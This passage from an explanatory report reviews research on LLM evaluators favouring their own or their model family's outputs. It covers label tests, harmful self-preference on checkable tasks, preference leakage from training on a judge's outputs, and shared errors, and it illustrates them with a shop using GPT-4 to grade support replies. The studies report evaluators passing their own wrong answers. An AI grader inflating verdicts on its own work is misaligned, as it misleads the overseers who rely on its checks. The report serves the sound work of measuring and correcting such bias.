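An experimenter can also keep the text the same and change only what the evaluator is told about its author. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), an early test of this kind, used real model names. The label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the text. Even Gemini gave higher scores to text labelled "Claude". These results may reflect the models' reputations more than any preference evaluators have for their own text.

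Chae, Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026) by leaving out the names. To remove differences in writing style as well, they had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences and repeat this 30 times. The same models then scored the resulting 300 sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

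Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own sets a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly all the other evaluators also rated its sets highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each evaluator, and excluded two evaluators that gave almost everything the same scores, the average self-preference fell to 0.003 points, indistinguishable from zero.

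Next they took sets that an evaluator had scored about equally, half its own and half by other models. They presented each set both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". Scores averaged 0.43 points higher under the "own" label, and the true author made no significant difference. All ten evaluators gave higher scores under the "own" label. Six raised their scores for "own" work and lowered them for "other" work, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "other" work and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised them for "own" work.

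Chae and colleagues see this as support for the recognition explanation in a broad sense, since a belief about authorship was enough to change the score. It doesn't show that evaluators form such a belief without being told who the author is. The unlabelled test is also weak evidence against familiarity, because every model chose from the same ready-made sentences and so had no wording of its own to find familiar.

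The researchers repeated the label test on 90 research proposals written by the ten models and found a smaller effect. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1.

The shop can keep authorship out of the evaluator's prompt by writing "check this reply" instead of "check the reply you just wrote." Grading in the same conversation also marks the reply as the model's own, because it appears as the model's previous turn. This may be part of why Khullar and colleagues found that models judged code less well in the conversation that had produced it.

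### When a model should prefer its own answers

A raw count of how often a model picks its own answers can't show favouritism, because a model that writes better answers should pick them more often. Suppose GPT-4 and a weaker model each reply to the same 100 customers, and people find GPT-4's reply better in 70 cases. If GPT-4 is the evaluator and agrees with people every time, it will pick its own reply 70 times without any bias.

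Now suppose the other model is just as good, and GPT-4 still picks itself 70 times:

| | Weaker rival | Equal rival |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer GPT-4's reply | 70 | 50 |
| GPT-4 picks its own reply | 70 | 70 |
| GPT-4 picks its own reply against people's judgement | 0 | At least 20 |

The raw figure is the same in both cases, so the shop needs an independent measure of which reply was better to tell them apart. Mahbub and Feng had one, because their multiple-choice questions had known answers. DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer 73% of the time, and its answer was the better one 66% of the time. The excess was therefore 7 percentage points, rather than the 23 suggested by comparison with an even split.

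A model that prefers its own text more than people do may simply prefer model-written text in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which five models, including GPT-4, chose between product descriptions written by a person and by a model. All five chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time. On average, the models chose their own text only 1.3 percentage points more often than they chose one another's, a difference well within chance. The experiment would probably have detected a gap of 5 points, though not a much smaller one. Human judges chose GPT-4's descriptions only 36% of the time, so replacing GPT-4 as the evaluator with any of the other four models would still have given verdicts far from theirs.

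## Experiments that separate favouritism from answer quality

Researchers have tried several ways to hold answer quality constant when testing for favouritism, but each leaves open a different explanation besides favouritism.

| What researchers look at | What they hold constant | What can still look like favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's own wrong answer next to a right one | Which answer is correct | The evaluator believes the wrong answer, whoever gives it |
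| The evaluator's verdicts on its own output next to outside graders' verdicts | Quality as the outside graders see it | Poor grading, or tastes the outside graders don't share |
| The evaluator's own output next to another with the same score | The score | A taste for a style that the evaluator's own output happens to have |
| The evaluator's own wrong answer, then another model's wrong answer in its place | The question, and the fact that the answer is wrong | One wrong answer is more convincing than the other |

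### Tasks with checkable answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models solved competition maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Each model compared its answers with those of the same seven other models. It saw every pair in both orders and could call a tie. An answer key, or a test run for code, determined which answers were correct.

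The researchers then picked out the pairs in which the evaluator's own answer was wrong and the other was right. They call the share of these pairs in which the evaluator still chose its own answer its harmful self-preference:

| Evaluator | Maths | Exam questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.7% | 30.1% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
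| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |

Stronger models made fewer errors but tended to stick to the ones they made more often, especially on maths and exam questions. When exactly one of the two maths answers was right, Qwen2.5 72B identified it 92.4% of the time. When it chose its own answer in these pairs, that answer was right 97.3% of the time. So most of its self-preference was deserved, even though it judged its own mistakes poorly.

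The 86.2% is a rough figure. It is the unweighted average of seven percentages, one for each opponent. Five of those are exactly 100%, which suggests they rest on very few cases, since a weak model seldom solves a maths problem that Qwen2.5 72B gets wrong.

Chen, Wei and colleagues also found that models that solve more tasks are more accurate evaluators, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. This is partly a result of how evaluator accuracy is measured. If a model has the right answer in 90 of 100 pairs where only one answer is right, it can score 90% as an evaluator by always choosing its own answer, without reading either one. This makes the correlation weaker evidence that strong models grade other models' work well.

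The bigger problem is that the count can't separate favouritism from shared errors, because a model that would answer C itself will probably vote for C whoever wrote it.

### Verdicts from outside graders

Most support replies have no marking key, so a shop would need someone else's opinion of their quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used three outside models for this: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their combined vote serves as the "gold" verdict, and the DBG score is the difference between the biased judge and the gold one:

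DBG = win rate the evaluator gives itself − win rate the outside models give it

On AlpacaEval, a set of typical chatbot requests, Qwen2.5 32B gave itself a win rate of 62.8% against Llama 3.1 70B. The outside models gave it 60.2%, so its DBG score was 2.6 points. Qwen2.5 72B gave itself 52.3% against the same opponent, while the outside models gave it 54.5%, so by this measure it slightly underrated its own answers. Comparing its score only with the 50.0% that Llama gave it would have suggested favouritism.

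Small models scored far higher than large ones (41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5 14B), and the researchers concluded that larger models show less self-preference. Random guessing is a simpler explanation for the small models' scores. A model that can't tell two answers apart and picks at random will choose its own about 50% of the time. If the outside models choose that model's answer 8% of the time, its DBG score is 42 points without any favouritism.

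The outside models' judgments are too imprecise to measure favouritism reliably in the larger models. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the outside models agreed with them 74% of the time, and the overall win rates differed by 3 points (63% and 66%). A DBG score of 2 or 3 points could easily come from the outside models' own errors.

Style also seems to matter. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same "attractive" style, the DBG score of the Llama 3.1 8B base model fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This fits the idea that evaluators favour familiar text, though some of the bias remained.

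Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people as the outside graders. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 outputs. Three trained raters scored each output on qualities such as completeness, correctness and helpfulness, and the nine models scored them too. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

evaluator's rating = a + b × human rating + c (only if the output is the evaluator's own)

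Here a accounts for how lenient or strict the evaluator is, b for how closely it follows people's ratings, and c is the self-preference. The full version adds terms for the quality being rated and for models of the same family. In the paper's illustration, a is 0, b is 0.8 and c is 0.25, so if people rate the evaluator's own output and another model's output 0.5 each, the evaluator gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40.

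In the real data, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own outputs higher than people's ratings warranted. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no such bias. Llama 3 8B rated itself too low, mainly on faithfulness to the source. The effects were small, around 0.02, with most average scores between 0.90 and 1. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only about that much, so the bias could decide which ranked first.

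If the human ratings are noisy, the regression can't fully adjust for quality, and some of a strong model's real advantage gets counted as favouritism. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement averaged only 0.28 on a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect. Still, the pattern held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for length and when they replaced the human ratings with ratings from models in other families.

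Other evaluators' rankings can also serve as the baseline. For each medical answer, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* takes the average rank given by the other evaluators and subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it. Because all of them rank the same answer, its quality cancels out. But the other evaluators' own answers are also being ranked. If each evaluator moves its own answer up, it pushes the others down, which makes every model look more biased.

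### Pairs of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models respond to 100 AlpacaEval requests. Two other models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every response from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two responses to the same request as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking were asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead. Both suggested tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375. An evaluator that consistently prefers one of these answers is probably responding to something other than quality.

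Each evaluator saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. The formula is:

bias = ρ − ρ₀

- ρ is the share of equal pairs containing the evaluator's own response in which it chose that response both times.
- ρ₀ is the same share for equal pairs written by two other models, with one response designated in advance as the target.

The baseline is necessary because evaluators often change their verdict when the order of the two responses changes. An evaluator that did not favour itself would therefore choose its own response in both orders for fewer than half of the pairs.

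LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest bias in its own favour. It chose its own response in 74.1% of 1,311 pairs. In the baseline of 890 pairs by other models, it chose the designated response 43.4% of the time, so its bias is 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own responses. It chose them in only 19.3% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42.2%, which gives a bias of −0.229.

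| Evaluator | ρ | ρ₀ | Bias | Correct on clearly unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.008 | 0.105 | −0.097 | 55% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 0.236 | 0.388 | −0.152 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% |

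Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine disfavoured themselves and three had a bias close to zero. The last column comes from a separate check, in which each evaluator judged 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Seven models got fewer than 80% of these right, and four of those did little better than chance, so the bias figures for these seven mean little. The other 13 were still split, with six favouring themselves, five disfavouring themselves and two close to zero.

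That may be why Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of almost zero in their unlabelled test. The average was still not significant when they included all ten evaluators and let the bias differ between them, but individual evaluators varied around it by roughly half a point on the 7-point scale. An average near zero can therefore hide some models that favour their own answers and others that mark them down.

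The bias can also change between versions of a model. DeepSeek-V3 was nearly neutral, but its successor, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a bias of +0.226. A team that has tested its evaluator would need to retest it after an upgrade.

The baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences, such as for a certain length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. An evaluator that prefers long answers and also writes them will choose its own more than half the time. In the baseline pairs, the designated answer is as likely to be the shorter one as the longer one, so the preference for length cancels out of ρ₀ but remains in ρ. LongCat's 0.307 may therefore include a preference for text like its own, whoever wrote it. This makes little practical difference to a team that grades only its own assistant's replies, because the verdicts are inflated either way.

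Responses counted as "equal" are also only approximately equal in quality. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same response, which is more than twice the allowed gap. Three human experts sorted 1,000 responses into groups of equal quality, and their groupings matched the automatic ones for 79.8% of pairs. That match is reasonably good, given that the researchers chose difficult cases. They also varied the allowed gap from 0 to 0.75 points and reached the same main conclusions.

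### A substitute wrong answer

An evaluator that got a question wrong may be unable to judge any answer to it, a problem that measuring harmful self-preference leaves unsolved. To test for this, Roytburg and colleagues took cases in which the evaluator's own answer was worse than a competing answer, replaced the evaluator's answer with a bad answer from another model, and asked for a new verdict. In the second comparison, the evaluator has no answer of its own to favour, but the question is just as hard.

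Write s(A, B) for the probability that the evaluator votes for A over B. For a single question, the excess is:

excess = s(own bad answer, better answer) − s(substitute bad answer, better answer)

The reported figure is the average over all such questions. If several models gave a bad answer to the same question, the researchers averaged over the substitutes first.

Take Qwen2.5 72B on the exam questions. When its own answer was wrong and the competing answer was right, it gave its own answer an average probability of 62.0%. When another model supplied the wrong answer, it still gave that answer 42.7%. The excess is 62.0 − 42.7 = 19.3 points. Roughly two thirds of the apparent self-preference would have been there without any "self" to prefer. (Chen, Wei and colleagues reported 73.5% for the same model on the same kind of question, but they counted final verdicts, whereas this is an average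 of probabilities.)

By this measure, GPT-4 showed the opposite result on XSUM, one of the news datasets in the 2024 self-recognition experiment. It gave its own inferior summaries an average of 47.2%, 22.8 points lower than the 70.0% it gave other models' inferior summaries.

Over 37,448 comparisons, the substitutes accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. About half of the experiments still showed a statistically significant excess. The 89.6% is an average that includes experiments like GPT-4's, where the excess was below zero, so the remaining bias varies by model.

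The choice of substitute affects the result, because two answers that lost to the same competitor may have lost by different margins. GPT-4's substitutes came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all much newer than GPT-4. If their losing summaries were still better than GPT-4's, GPT-4 would have been right to give them more votes. The −22.8 is therefore good evidence that the original findings overstated GPT-4's favouritism, but poor evidence that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

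For a large evaluator the error could go the other way. Most of the available substitutes come from weaker models, whose wrong answers may be easier to see through. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the test on maths, exam questions and code with two stricter choices of substitute. One used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the evaluator, so that just the explanation differed. The other used only the two models closest to the evaluator in overall accuracy. Three of the eleven evaluators had a positive excess under both:

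| Evaluator | Excess, same wrong answer | Excess, models of similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 points (standard error 2.5) | 7.9 points (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 11.8 points (2.4) | 3.9 points (3.9) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.5 points (2.3) | 2.1 points (3.2) |

The first column is fairly strong evidence of a real preference, because these evaluators backed the same wrong answer more readily when it came with their own explanation. The second column is less certain, because only Qwen2.5 72B's excess is about twice its standard error and the other two could be zero.

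### Why the size of the model points both ways

Two of these studies seem to contradict each other about the effect of model size. Chen, Wang and colleagues found less self-preference in larger models, while Roytburg and colleagues found more, even though they reused the first team's published answers. The table shows Roytburg and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, always against Llama 3.1 70B. The third column is calculated from the other two.

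| Evaluator | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest model votes for a worse answer half the time, whoever wrote it, so its DBG score of 41.7 points comes from guessing. Larger models make fewer mistakes on both their own answers and other models' answers, so the total error falls. But they improve more on other models' answers, so the excess error on their own answers grows. Qwen2.5 32B's error rate is less than half as high when another model wrote the worse answer.

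The exam questions show a similar trend, with the excess rising from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5 3B to 19.3 for Qwen2.5 72B, and from −12.6 for Llama 3.2 3B to 23.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Some of this increase may come from the weaker substitutes available for large models. The two findings are compatible, because most of the self-preference that researchers have measured can come from evaluators failing at questions they can't answer while some of the larger models also show favouritism.

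Size alone doesn't determine whether a model favours its own answers, since some capable models in the equal-quality test favoured their own and others were biased against them. The evidence is also getting old, as most of it comes from models released in 2024, and the newest in that test, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, date from 2025.

### What a new evaluator can fix

A false refund promise does the customer the same harm whether GPT-4 passed it because of favouritism or because it lacked the information to spot the error. The cause matters when the shop decides what to do about the missed errors.

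The substitute test can be adapted for this. In the earlier made-up example, GPT-4 passed 60 of its own 100 wrong replies. The shop could collect another 100 wrong replies to similar questions, written by human agents or by a different model, and have GPT-4 grade those as well. The errors should be about equally hard to spot. Two possible results would point to different remedies:

| Wrong replies GPT-4 passes | Its own (of 100) | Others' (of 100) | Likely main cause |
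|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 60 | 55 | GPT-4 can't check these replies reliably |
| Result B | 60 | 20 | GPT-4 favours its own replies |

In result B, an unrelated model of the same ability might miss only about 20 errors, so changing the evaluator would be worthwhile. In result A, the same change would catch about five more errors. To do better, the shop would need an evaluator that can work out what the policy requires in these cases. Giving GPT-4 the relevant policy clause may also help.

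An unrelated model can easily be a worse evaluator than the model that wrote the output. In the equal-quality study, GLM-4.5-Air, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking picked the clearly better response only 51% to 55% of the time. The prompt required a single-letter answer, which may have hurt the last two because they normally reason at length first. Still, a team that chose one of these models for its reputation and used a similar prompt would have replaced a biased evaluator with one that could barely identify the better response.

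Chen, Wei and colleagues recommend checking how well a model performs a task before trusting it to grade that task. A shop could have each candidate grader draft replies to a sample of real messages. This check is only a first filter, because grading may be easier than writing.

The shop should also consider how often favouritism could change a verdict. Suppose the evaluator compares two versions of the assistant, and the version that runs on the evaluator's own model gives the worse reply in 10 of every 100 pairs. If the evaluator made errors at the same rates as Qwen2.5 72B on the exam questions, it would wrongly choose its own model's reply in about 6 of those 10 pairs. About 4 of those errors would have happened whichever model wrote the reply, and favouritism would add the other 2. Two verdicts in 100 could change which version wins if the two are nearly equal, but not if one is much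 better.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Before changing models, a team might ask the evaluator to reason step by step and then give its verdict. Whether this reduces self-preference is disputed.

Chen, Wei and colleagues report the best results for it. They tested five models on the same three tasks, and harmful self-preference fell in all 15 combinations. The drop was large for Qwen2.5 7B on maths (from 56.9% to 19.3%) but small for Llama 3.3 70B on exam questions (from 73.4% to 68.5%). DeepSeek's models trained to reason at length, built on similar Llama and Qwen models, did better still in every combination. On code, the one based on Qwen 32B chose its own wrong answer only 5.4% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the ordinary Qwen2.5 32B without reasoning. But these reasoning models also wrote their own answers, so they were judging a different set of mistakes.

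Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with the substitute answers. These are the excesses in percentage points, without reasoning and then with it:

| Evaluator | Maths | Exam questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
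| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

The excess fell in 11 of the 15 combinations. Three of the four increases were on maths, where the figures without reasoning rest on few examples, only 28 for Qwen2.5 14B. The paper calls the results inconsistent and describes a rise on the exam questions, but its table shows the excess falling there for all five models.

The total vote for the evaluator's own wrong answer did rise on the exam questions for four of the five models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it went from 35.5% to 46.0%, but the vote for other models' wrong answers rose even more, from about 35% to 58%. Reasoning seems to have made Llama more confident in wrong answers in general, while its preference for its own disappeared. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that the total fell for the same models on the same kind of question. The two teams scored the votes differently, which may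 explain part of the disagreement.

The studies of open-ended requests are less encouraging. Yang and colleagues had four models with a strong bias in their own favour reason before judging, and this sometimes raised the bias slightly. Judging each quality separately lowered the bias in all four. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared three models built on the Qwen2.5 32B base. The ordinary chat version had a DBG score of 2.6 points, and the two reasoning models scored 0.6 and 4.8. These differences are within measurement error, so they don't show that reasoning raises or lowers the bias.

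Reasoning may help most where the evaluator can work out the right answer for itself, as it can with code. For example, it can work out whether day 40 falls within a 30-day refund period, but not whether an apology sounds sincere. In the tests by Chen, Wei and colleagues, ordinary models wrote roughly 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning per verdict, and the reasoning models wrote 400 to 1,500. That is a modest addition for checks that run overnight, but it matters more when a customer is waiting for the reply. A shop that tries reasoning should compare the evaluator's true negative rate before and after, because an evaluator can lose its favouritism and still approve more wrong answers, as Llama 3.1 8B did on the exam questions.

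## Experiments with evaluators from the same and from different model families

If GPT-4 overrates its own outputs, a team can use another model as the evaluator. A newer OpenAI model might still overrate them because it writes in much the same way. A model from another developer is less likely to do so. Whether this justifies the extra work of using a second provider depends on how much models overrate outputs from their own family and how many mistakes the two developers' models share.

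### Four families grading one another

*Who Judges Matters* reports a September 2026 experiment that directly measured whether evaluators prefer answers from their own model family. It used four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Each family answered 194 chat prompts, and an evaluator from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders. With six pairs per prompt, this gave 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgements. No evaluator graded its own answers, so any preference for its own family had to be for another model's answers.

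A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and scores were averaged over the two orders. A family's "support" from an evaluator is its average score.

Testing for bias by looking at one evaluator at a time can mislead, because some families' answers do better than others overall. The Qwen evaluator gave Qwen's answers a support of 0.620 and the other families' answers 0.460 on average, a gap of 0.160. The Yi evaluator gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others 0.501. These figures make Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair, but Qwen's answers did best overall and Yi's did worst, so even an impartial Qwen evaluator would have put Qwen ahead.

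Comparing different evaluators' scores for the same answers is a better test of whether evaluators favour their own model family. Qwen's evaluator scored Qwen's answers 0.076 higher than the other three evaluators' average of 0.544. Yi's evaluator favoured Yi's answers by the same amount, compared with the other three evaluators' average of 0.421.

| Family | Support from its own evaluator | Average support from the other three | Lift | Gap within its own evaluator's scores |
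|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |

(Rounding accounts for small mismatches, and the last column for Gemma and Llama follows from the published support.)

The algebra behind this is short. Each cell is a sum of three parts:

support = 0.5 + strength of the candidate + this evaluator's favour for this candidate

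Strength and favour are deviations from an average, so the other three families' values must average minus one third of the first family's. That gives:

gap within one evaluator's scores = 4/3 × (strength + favour)

lift between evaluators = 4/3 × favour

Qwen's gap of 0.160 consists of 0.084 from strength and 0.076 from favour. Yi's favour is the same size, but it doesn't show in the gap because strength contributes −0.080 and offsets it.

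The average lift was 6.7 percentage points. Part of this comes from the baseline, because the other three evaluators also favoured their own families over the candidate. Average support from a family's own evaluator was 0.551, about 5 points above the 0.5 that a neutral evaluator would give on average.

The researchers tested whether evaluators favored answers from their own model family because those answers were better in ways that evaluators from other families missed. Three people labeled 400 pairs without knowing which model had written which answer. The researchers dropped one person's labels under criteria set in advance. The other two people agreed on 266 pairs, a modest level (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.482). Adding the human verdicts to the statistical model left the family effect essentially unchanged: on a log-odds scale, it was 0.382 with them and 0.370 without.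 Differences in quality that people could see don't explain the preference, though labels this noisy could miss smaller differences.

Familiar wording explains more of the family effect. Text from an evaluator's own family was much more predictable to it, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for text from other families. Once the statistical model included predictability, the family effect fell by 61%. This extends the finding of Wataoka and colleagues from a model's own text to its family's, but it is still a correlation. Whatever makes text from the same family predictable may also lead the evaluator to favor it for other reasons.

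The effect was positive in all 72 versions of the analysis, but its size ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Dropping Qwen as an evaluator reduced the effect to 3.7 points.

The order of the answers caused more problems than model family did. Reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases overall and in 78.8% for Gemma. If an evaluator ignores order and picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, its verdict changes in 2p(1 − p) of cases, which can't exceed half. Gemma must therefore have been influenced by the order, and its rate fits an evaluator that picks the first answer about 88% of the time. Used alone, Gemma disagreed with the balanced group of four on 58.3% of comparisons, and Qwen on 22.1%. A team with a Qwen assistant that switched its evaluator from Qwen to Gemma would have avoided a lift of 7.6 points, but its new evaluator would have mostly chosen the first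 answer.

### Newer models and mixed results

The four families in that experiment date from 2024, but *The Judge Is Not Impartial* used current models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each of the eight models ranked all eight models' answers to 620 questions from clinicians. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did, and the two models in a family ranked that family's two answers 1.27 places higher than models from other families did.

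The paper doesn't separate a model's preference for its own answer from its preference for its sibling's, but the two averages are enough to estimate both. Let x be how much higher a model ranks its own answer than the other families' models do, and y the same for its sibling's answer. The seven outsiders in the first figure include the sibling, which pulls their average by y/7:

x − y/7 = 1.22

(x + y)/2 = 1.27

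This gives x ≈ 1.39 and y ≈ 1.15. On average, the bias towards a sibling's answer was more than four fifths as large as the bias towards a model's own answer, so having the sibling do the grading instead would remove little of the bias. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't yet clear which family's rankings are closer to an expert's.

Other studies find less, or nothing:

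- *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested evaluators that handle images as well as text. Nine of the 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models showed a bias in the relative's favour. Chance would give about six, so this is weak evidence.
- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 72B Qwen evaluator gave its own family a win rate 2.8 points lower than the other evaluators did.
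- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for evaluators to go easy on their own families. Its least stable evaluator was Gemini 3.1 Pro used alone, which also agreed least with people.
- *CoEval* (2026) ranked models with a group of evaluators, then dropped every evaluator from the same vendor as the model it was grading. No ranking changed, and no score moved by more than 0.016. In a group, though, the other members dilute one relative's favour.

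An evaluator related to the generator does the least harm when it is equally related to every candidate. *User as Code* (2026) compared memory systems for personal assistants, using Gemini 3 Flash both to write the answers for every system and to grade them. When Claude Opus 4.7 regraded everything, the rankings stayed the same, but on one of the two benchmarks it scored every system 2 to 6 points lower. Self-evaluation would therefore have led to the same choice of system, but it might have overstated the system's accuracy.

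### Preference leakage

An evaluator can also be related to a generator through its training data. Suppose the shop wants a cheaper assistant, so it trains a small open model on thousands of GPT-4's replies and uses GPT-4 to judge whether the result is good enough. GPT-4 can score the small model too highly because that model learned to write from GPT-4's replies. Li and colleagues call this inflation preference leakage. They distinguish three cases: the evaluator and the model that wrote the training data are the same model, one inherits from the other through training, or both belong to one family.

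Their leakage score, introduced earlier, compares evaluators on the same candidate, as the lift does. If GPT-4o gives its student (the model trained on its answers) a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure exceeds it by 20%. The score is the mean of this excess for the two students. It ranged from 23.6% when the evaluator had written the training data down to 2.8% for distant members of a family. The higher figure depends heavily on which two evaluators are compared:

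| Models that wrote the training data and graded | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score near zero means that the two evaluators treat both students alike. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could still have the same bias. If they do, replacing GPT-4o with Llama would help the shop little, even though the models come from different companies.

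The bias doesn't seem to depend on the evaluators recognizing their students' text. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify it, the evaluators did about as well as guessing. The text did carry traces of its source, since a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three sets of students apart 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove those traces reduced the bias. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the characteristic style, and to 9.8% without the characteristic formatting.

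The score also depended on how the student learned. The 23.6% came from imitating GPT-4o's or Gemini's answers. The score was 5.2% when the student learned only from their choices between pairs of answers, and −2.7% when a few of their answers were put in the prompt as examples. It rose steadily with the share of model-written training data, with no safe threshold. It was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths, and higher on writing and programming.

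*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found no leakage in a realistic project, though its test was weak. The researchers trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured text that resembled Claude's, the gap between its scores and GPT-6.1 Sol's should have widened as the training set grew from 1,000 to 3,800 examples. The gap did not grow consistently enough to meet the researchers' criterion for bias. But they trained each version only once, and even the smallest training set came entirely from Claude, so much of any leakage could already have been present at 1,000 examples.

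### Unrelated models that make the same mistakes

Changing families does less about shared errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike two models are by how often they give the same answers, right or wrong, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

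Take two models that each get half of a set of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 25% of questions, and they would choose the same wrong option on another 8.3%, so the expected agreement is 33.3%. If they actually agree on 60%, their similarity is (0.6 − 0.333) ÷ 0.667 = 0.4. (The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.)

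The researchers then had nine evaluators mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 hard exam questions, without an answer key. Evaluators gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, because accurate models give the same correct answers. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and it was generally weaker for larger evaluators. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

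Goel and colleagues describe this as an affinity bias, like a recruiter's preference for candidates with skills similar to their own. The same pattern would appear without any preference if the evaluator and the model it grades make the same errors. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher marks. Under either explanation, checking an evaluator's brand is not a reliable way for the shop to judge its independence.

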